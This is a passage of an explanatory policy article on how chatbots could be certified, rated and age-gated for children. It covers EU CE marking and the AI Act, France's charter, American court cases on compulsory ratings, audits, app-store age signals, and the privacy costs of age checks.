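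In the EU, riskier products such as pacemakers must be assessed before sale by an outside organisation. National authorities approve and supervise these organisations, so they should catch a careless one sooner than the FTC caught those that certified children's apps. But approved testers still make mistakes. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. The auditors had examined procedures and paperwork, and PIP hid the silicone when they visited. An auditor who certifies how an AI company manages its work could miss a dangerous chatbot in a similar way.

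| Issuer | Example | Main advantage for rating chatbots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry board | ESRB | Companies cooperate | Depends on the companies it rates |
| State office | Brazil's Ministry of Justice | Can demand information and overrule companies | Political pressure |
| Non-profit | Common Sense Media | Can test and publish without permission | No right to see companies' records |
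| Accredited testers | EU testing bodies | A public authority supervises them | The maker usually pays |

### Would a chatbot need a CE mark?

The letters CE on a toaster mean that its maker declares that it complies with EU law. For many products, no outside body checks this before sale, so the CE mark is often not a true certification mark.

The EU's AI Act extends the CE mark to AI systems it classes as high-risk, mostly according to their purpose. These include software for screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and grading exams. General assistants such as ChatGPT and companions such as Replika aren't included, so they don't need a CE mark under the Act, and their makers can't use one to advertise them as safe for children.

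Other parts of the Act do apply to ordinary chatbots. Companies must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks. None of these duties leads to a label that would help a parent choose a chatbot.

A chatbot can become high-risk if a company offers it for a listed purpose. A homework helper that only explains fractions would normally stay outside the category, but a version that graded a school's pupils or assigned them to classes would normally need the mark once the high-risk rules apply. Its maker could still do the assessment itself, because the Act mainly requires outside assessors for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

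Toys sold in the EU, including talking teddy bears, must carry a CE mark. The mark has traditionally covered dangers such as choking and toxic paint. From 2030, a new EU regulation will also require toymakers to consider how connected toys affect children's mental health.

More than 140 organisations and experts want the EU to define what makes a digital service suitable for children. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), a letter to the president of the European Commission, they call for minimum standards for each age group up to 18, and for bans or age limits on especially risky features. They also want to require companies to prove that their services are safe. The letter covers AI systems as well as games and social media. Common standards would help any of the four kinds of issuer, because each now has to set its own pass mark.

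### What France's charter promises

For a day in November 2026, France seemed close to certifying chatbots for children. President Emmanuel Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that AI companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification" of models before children could use them, according to La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l’IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026). The companies were to sign a charter at the Paris Peace Forum the next day, November 10.

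The charter contains much less than that. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reports that the word "certification" doesn't appear in it, and that the companies themselves will do the testing before release, "where relevant". Le Courrier de France is a newspaper produced entirely by AI, so its report is weak evidence by itself. But it is consistent with the headings in the official publication, Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). Those headings cover common principles, a commitment to independent research, the organisation of a research programme, and methods of evaluation, and none mentions certification.

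OpenAI, which signed the charter, describes it in similar terms in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. OpenAI has pledged $2 million, and the researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results. This research could produce better tests, which any certifier would need, but it doesn't give anyone the power to keep a failing chatbot away from children.

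On the same day, a commission of nine experts gave Macron a much tougher proposal, which would require consumer chatbots to pass an evaluation by specialists from several fields before going on sale. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) confirms this recommendation, which is one of 18. According to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, the evaluation is modelled on the approval of medicines. Chatbots would also need to satisfy the evaluators to stay on the market, and professional tools would be exempt.

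That would effectively be certification, with the state deciding which chatbots could be sold. But unlike a medicine, a chatbot changes after approval. The commission seems to recognise this, since it wants control to continue after a chatbot goes on sale. France might also struggle to impose such a system alone, because the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU. Macron says he will push for European regulation, but the government had not adopted the commission's proposal when Le Fil IA published its summary.

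### Why America can't simply require ratings

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects films, books and games, and generally prevents the government from making people express opinions they don't hold. Both protections make it harder to impose compulsory ratings.

The Dallas case, *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, concerned the film *Viva Maria!*, which the city's board had classified as unsuitable for under-16s. The Supreme Court objected that the criteria, which included whether a film might encourage "sexual promiscuity", were too vague for anyone to know what they covered. It didn't rule out official classification under clear standards. A law against "emotionally manipulative" chatbots could easily run into the same objection, while one against chatbots that send children unprompted messages would be much clearer.

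In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors. It held that games have full First Amendment protection and that California hadn't shown that violent games caused the harm it feared. Shops were already voluntarily refusing most young buyers, which made the law harder to justify. California had also wanted a large "18" on the boxes, but a lower court had rejected this because it found that the "18" didn't convey any fact without a valid ban on sales.

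*Book People v. Wong* is an even closer parallel to a compulsory chatbot rating. A 2023 Texas law required booksellers to rate books for sexual content before selling them to state schools. If the state's education agency disagreed with a rating, the bookseller had to adopt the agency's version or lose the right to sell to those schools. Two bookshops and several trade groups sued. Texas compared the ratings to nutrition labels on food, but in January 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the comparison because booksellers would have had to weigh context and community standards to rate each book, rather than report facts such as calorie counts. The court kept the law on hold.

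A law requiring a "suitable for 13-year-olds" label would probably be just as vulnerable in court. American courts more readily accept requirements to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, so a state might be able to make companies disclose that a chatbot remembers earlier conversations. A test result is harder to classify. "Suggested a crisis line in 23% of tests" is a fact, but the company could argue that the choice of test and the implication that 23% is bad are opinions.

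Official warnings can fail for similar reasons. The appeals court that heard the Texas booksellers' case also let the state require age checks on pornography sites, but did not let it require health warnings there. California has adopted a milder warning. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have had to disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That statement is hard to dispute, but it is little help in choosing between two chatbots.

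Legislators can't easily solve the problem by writing a private rating into law either. In 1970 federal courts in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania rejected rules that gave legal force to the film industry's ratings. Minnesota later tried to fine under-17s $25 for buying or renting M-rated games, and lost in court in 2008. One objection to such laws is that they let a private board decide what is illegal and change its criteria at will. Britain has no equivalent constitutional barrier, and in 2012 it gave legal force to PEGI's ratings of 12 and above.

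An American state could probably publish its own ratings, because governments may express opinions, but it couldn't threaten shops that ignored them. In 1963 the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from pressuring distributors with lists of objectionable books and follow-up visits from the police.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. Character.AI argued that they were when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that stage, and the company later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. If other courts also decline to treat chatbot replies as speech, states will have more freedom to regulate chatbots than books.

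Governments can already punish companies over misleading voluntary labels. The FTC did this with TRUSTe, and the eight states suing OpenAI are trying something similar over ChatGPT's age ratings. Laws against deception can make a voluntary rating less misleading, but they can't require a company to get one.

### Audits instead of labels

Several American proposals would require an outside audit without requiring a public grade. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been promoting rival ballot measures in California, agreed on a joint one. It called for parental controls, age estimation, and independent audits of the risks chatbots pose to children, with reports to the state's attorney general. Because OpenAI helped write these rules for its own products, they may have been practical, or may just have been easy for it to meet.

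California legislators removed an audit requirement from the state's companion chatbot bill before passing it in 2025. Another bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, would originally have created a state standards board to sort children's AI products by risk, but legislators dropped the board too. By September 2025 the bill would instead have prohibited companion chatbots for minors, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month because he feared it could stop minors from using chatbots altogether.

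At the national level, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to independent audits in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. The agreement concerns the most advanced AI in general and wasn't written for children's use of chatbots. Because it is only "morally binding", nobody can go to court if a company breaks it.

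Audits may have a better chance than ratings in American courts if auditors report what they measured. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement for companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material, because it would have made companies give opinions on what was harmful. An audit law would also have to settle who chooses and pays the auditor, since a company could otherwise look for a lenient one.

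An auditor's private report to a regulator can be much more detailed than a label. It could describe every failed conversation, including test questions that would become useless if they were published and the company saw them. But parents wouldn't learn anything unless the regulator acted or published a summary.

### App stores and age signals

An app store is the most obvious place to enforce a rating, because it can refuse to download an 18+ app to a child's phone, but it must know which users are children. In March 2025, Utah passed the first American law requiring app stores to establish users' ages. Under such laws, minors need a parent's consent to download apps, and the store tells developers which age group a user belongs to.

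A similar law in Texas also required developers to rate their apps by age and explain the ratings. Industry and student groups sued. In December 2025, days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it, comparing it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed. In June 2025, the Supreme Court had allowed the state to require age checks on pornography sites, but those sites hold material that states can legally keep from children, while app stores also offer dictionaries, newspapers and Bibles.

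California has chosen a lighter approach, due to start in January 2027. A parent setting up a child's phone or computer enters the child's age, and the device then sends apps a signal showing whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. Users don't have to send a chatbot company identity documents such as a passport, and a developer that receives the signal can't claim not to know that the user is a child. This is much like the "child flag" that Ambrose recommends. But it depends on a parent setting up the device and entering the right age, and when a child borrows an adult's laptop, apps receive the adult's signal.

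Brazil passed a law in 2025 that also requires app stores and operating systems to send age signals to apps. The American constitutional problem doesn't apply there, so Brazil may be the first large test of combining age signals with state ratings.

### What about the browser?

Many chatbots also work in a web browser, where the app store's rating doesn't appear. On an iPhone, a parent who blocks apps rated above 13+ hasn't blocked the same companies' websites. Websites have separate settings, and the parent may need to enter each address. Other chatbots are built into apps that children already use. A child who uses Snapchat to message friends also has its chatbot, My AI, and the rating covers Snapchat as a whole.

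People have tried to rate the web before. From the 1990s, website owners could fill in a questionnaire about sex, violence and language and add the resulting label to their pages' code. Microsoft's Internet Explorer could read these labels and block pages that exceeded limits set by a parent. Few sites labelled themselves, so parents had to either block most of the web or allow unlabelled pages and lose most of the protection. The Internet Content Rating Association's labelling scheme closed in 2010.

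Many pornography sites still use a simpler label, "Restricted to Adults", which parental-control software can recognise. Chatbot companies could put a similar age label in their websites' code at almost no cost. There are far fewer popular chatbots than websites, so browser makers could also keep a list of rated chatbots. This wouldn't require anybody to verify a child's identity, but the child would need to use a browser with the controls switched on.

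Schools have more control, because they choose the software, manage pupils' accounts and can block websites on their own networks. A school district could refuse to buy a chatbot that hadn't passed an outside test. Districts buy for thousands of children at once, so companies would have a good reason to get their chatbots tested. *Book People* is a reason for some caution about making the seller do the rating, but a district could use its own experts or an outside laboratory. None of this helps when pupils use their own phones after school.

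### The chatbot as its own gatekeeper

Only the chatbot company can check users both in the app and in the browser. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether five of the most popular chatbots did so. The researchers chose ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, whose policies generally barred children under 13. (Google allowed younger children to use Gemini through accounts supervised by a parent.)

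The researchers wrote messages for imaginary children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some messages revealed the age directly, such as "i am in kindrgartin". Others contained only hints, such as a question about a children's television programme or a sum from the child's school year. The researchers used software to send the messages to the chatbots and ask them to estimate the user's age. They ran 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026, with a total of 4,890 exchanges.

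When the messages stated the user's age, the chatbots' estimates were 93% to 99% accurate. When they only hinted at it, accuracy started at 19% and rose to 42% as the chat went on. Yet none of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some insisted that the user wasn't a child while replying with emojis and childish slang.

The messages came from researchers, and real children might reveal their age more or less often. Guessing age from hints is also too inaccurate to justify removing users, since an adult may ask about *Peppa Pig* on behalf of a toddler. But a chatbot doesn't need subtle detection when a user writes "I am 9 years old". The researchers built a small demonstration chatbot that could act on age, so the companies' chatbots probably failed to do so more because of the companies' choices than because of technical difficulty.

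The study ended before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which does act on an estimate of age. OpenAI has said that its system considers factors such as the time of day when people use ChatGPT, how long they have had an account and the age they gave. The system failed to identify the self-declared 13-year-olds in Common Sense Media's test, though a week may have been too short. Koh, who reported on the launch, argues for compulsory age checks. Common Sense Media's more basic criticism is that the teenage version isn't safe enough even for those who reach it.

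Age estimation also involves a trade-off between missing minors and misclassifying adults, which better technology can reduce but not remove. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teenage version, so one in three people there would be an adult. The other 10,000 minors would keep the adult version. Making the system stricter would catch more of them, but it would also move more adults to the teenage version, and those adults might leave for a rival. A company that sets its own threshold therefore has a commercial reason to treat doubtful cases as adults.

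Regulators can change a company's incentives by fining it directly. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. It found, among other things, that the company had no effective way to check ages, even though it claimed to exclude minors. The fine didn't depend on whether people used Replika through an app or a browser. Regulators will find it harder to collect fines from a small developer with no offices or assets in Europe.

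### What age checks cost in privacy

Keeping children out means checking adults too. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can get the full version back by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company. Many people would rather not link their passport to a service they tell about their health problems. The images can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users. Many had sent the photographs to appeal a decision about their age.

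A company can estimate users' ages from their conversations without asking for a passport, but it has to analyse what everyone writes. A person might reasonably object to a system that studies her habits to guess her age, although the extra intrusion may seem small because chatbot companies already store and process those conversations.

The best reply to the privacy objection is to send less information. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes reusable age tokens, which let a user prove her age once on her own device and then share only an answer such as "over 18". The chatbot company never sees a birth date or a document. Someone still has to issue the token, though, and people without identity papers or a recent phone may have trouble getting one. Under California's law, a parent enters the child's age, which is less reliable than checking an identity document but much less intrusive.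 That tradeoff seems fair when the aim is to keep a nine-year-old away from a romantic companion chatbot.

### Who should decide, parents or the state?

Age limits can also override sensible parents. A mother may think her mature 15-year-old can use an assistant rated 16. Many British parents knowingly ignore PEGI's advice in the same way. In *Brown*, Justice Scalia complained that California's law supported only "what the State thinks parents ought to want".

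Parental controls largely meet this objection, because a parent can lift the restriction for one app. The choice of default then matters most. German games companies apparently understood this, since they kept spending switched on by default. Blocking highly rated chatbots until a parent approves them protects children whose parents never look at the settings, and takes other parents about a minute.

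Parental consent works less well for teenagers who have good reasons not to ask. A gay 16-year-old with hostile parents may want information that he can't safely ask permission to read. He might also be one of the lonely users most at risk from a companion chatbot. Requiring consent for companions and similar features, but not for ordinary questions, would reduce the conflict. Chatbots would then need separate settings for the two, and many questions about loneliness would fall in between.

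### Would children move to unrated chatbots?

Strict rules could drive users to products that ignore them. Tech Policy Press points out that after Louisiana and other states required age checks on pornography sites, some people hid their location with a VPN and others moved to sites that didn't check. In a 2025 study of Google searches, Lang and colleagues found that after these laws took effect, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest non-compliant site rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Non-compliant sites also gained visitors in Britain after its age-check law took effect.

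Most of the people behind those figures were presumably adults avoiding an identity check. Search figures also don't measure visits, and the study couldn't show what children did. A determined 16-year-old may well learn to use a VPN, but a nine-year-old using ChatGPT for help with spelling is less likely to. A rule that stops the younger child and delays the older one may still be worth having.

Teenagers have more ways to avoid age restrictions on chatbots than on pornography sites. Tech Policy Press mentions models that people can download and run on their own computers, where no store or company can see who is typing. Teenagers may also leave a restricted version if it seems worse than the adult one. The teenage version has to be useful as well as safe, because a 15-year-old would have a good reason to look elsewhere if it refused to discuss sex, drugs or sadness.

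App stores could make it harder for companies to leave a rating scheme by blocking unrated chatbots on children's phones, as console makers already do with unrated games. But then even a small company with a safe and useful homework helper would need a rating, and it may not be able to afford to have experts mark thousands of test conversations.
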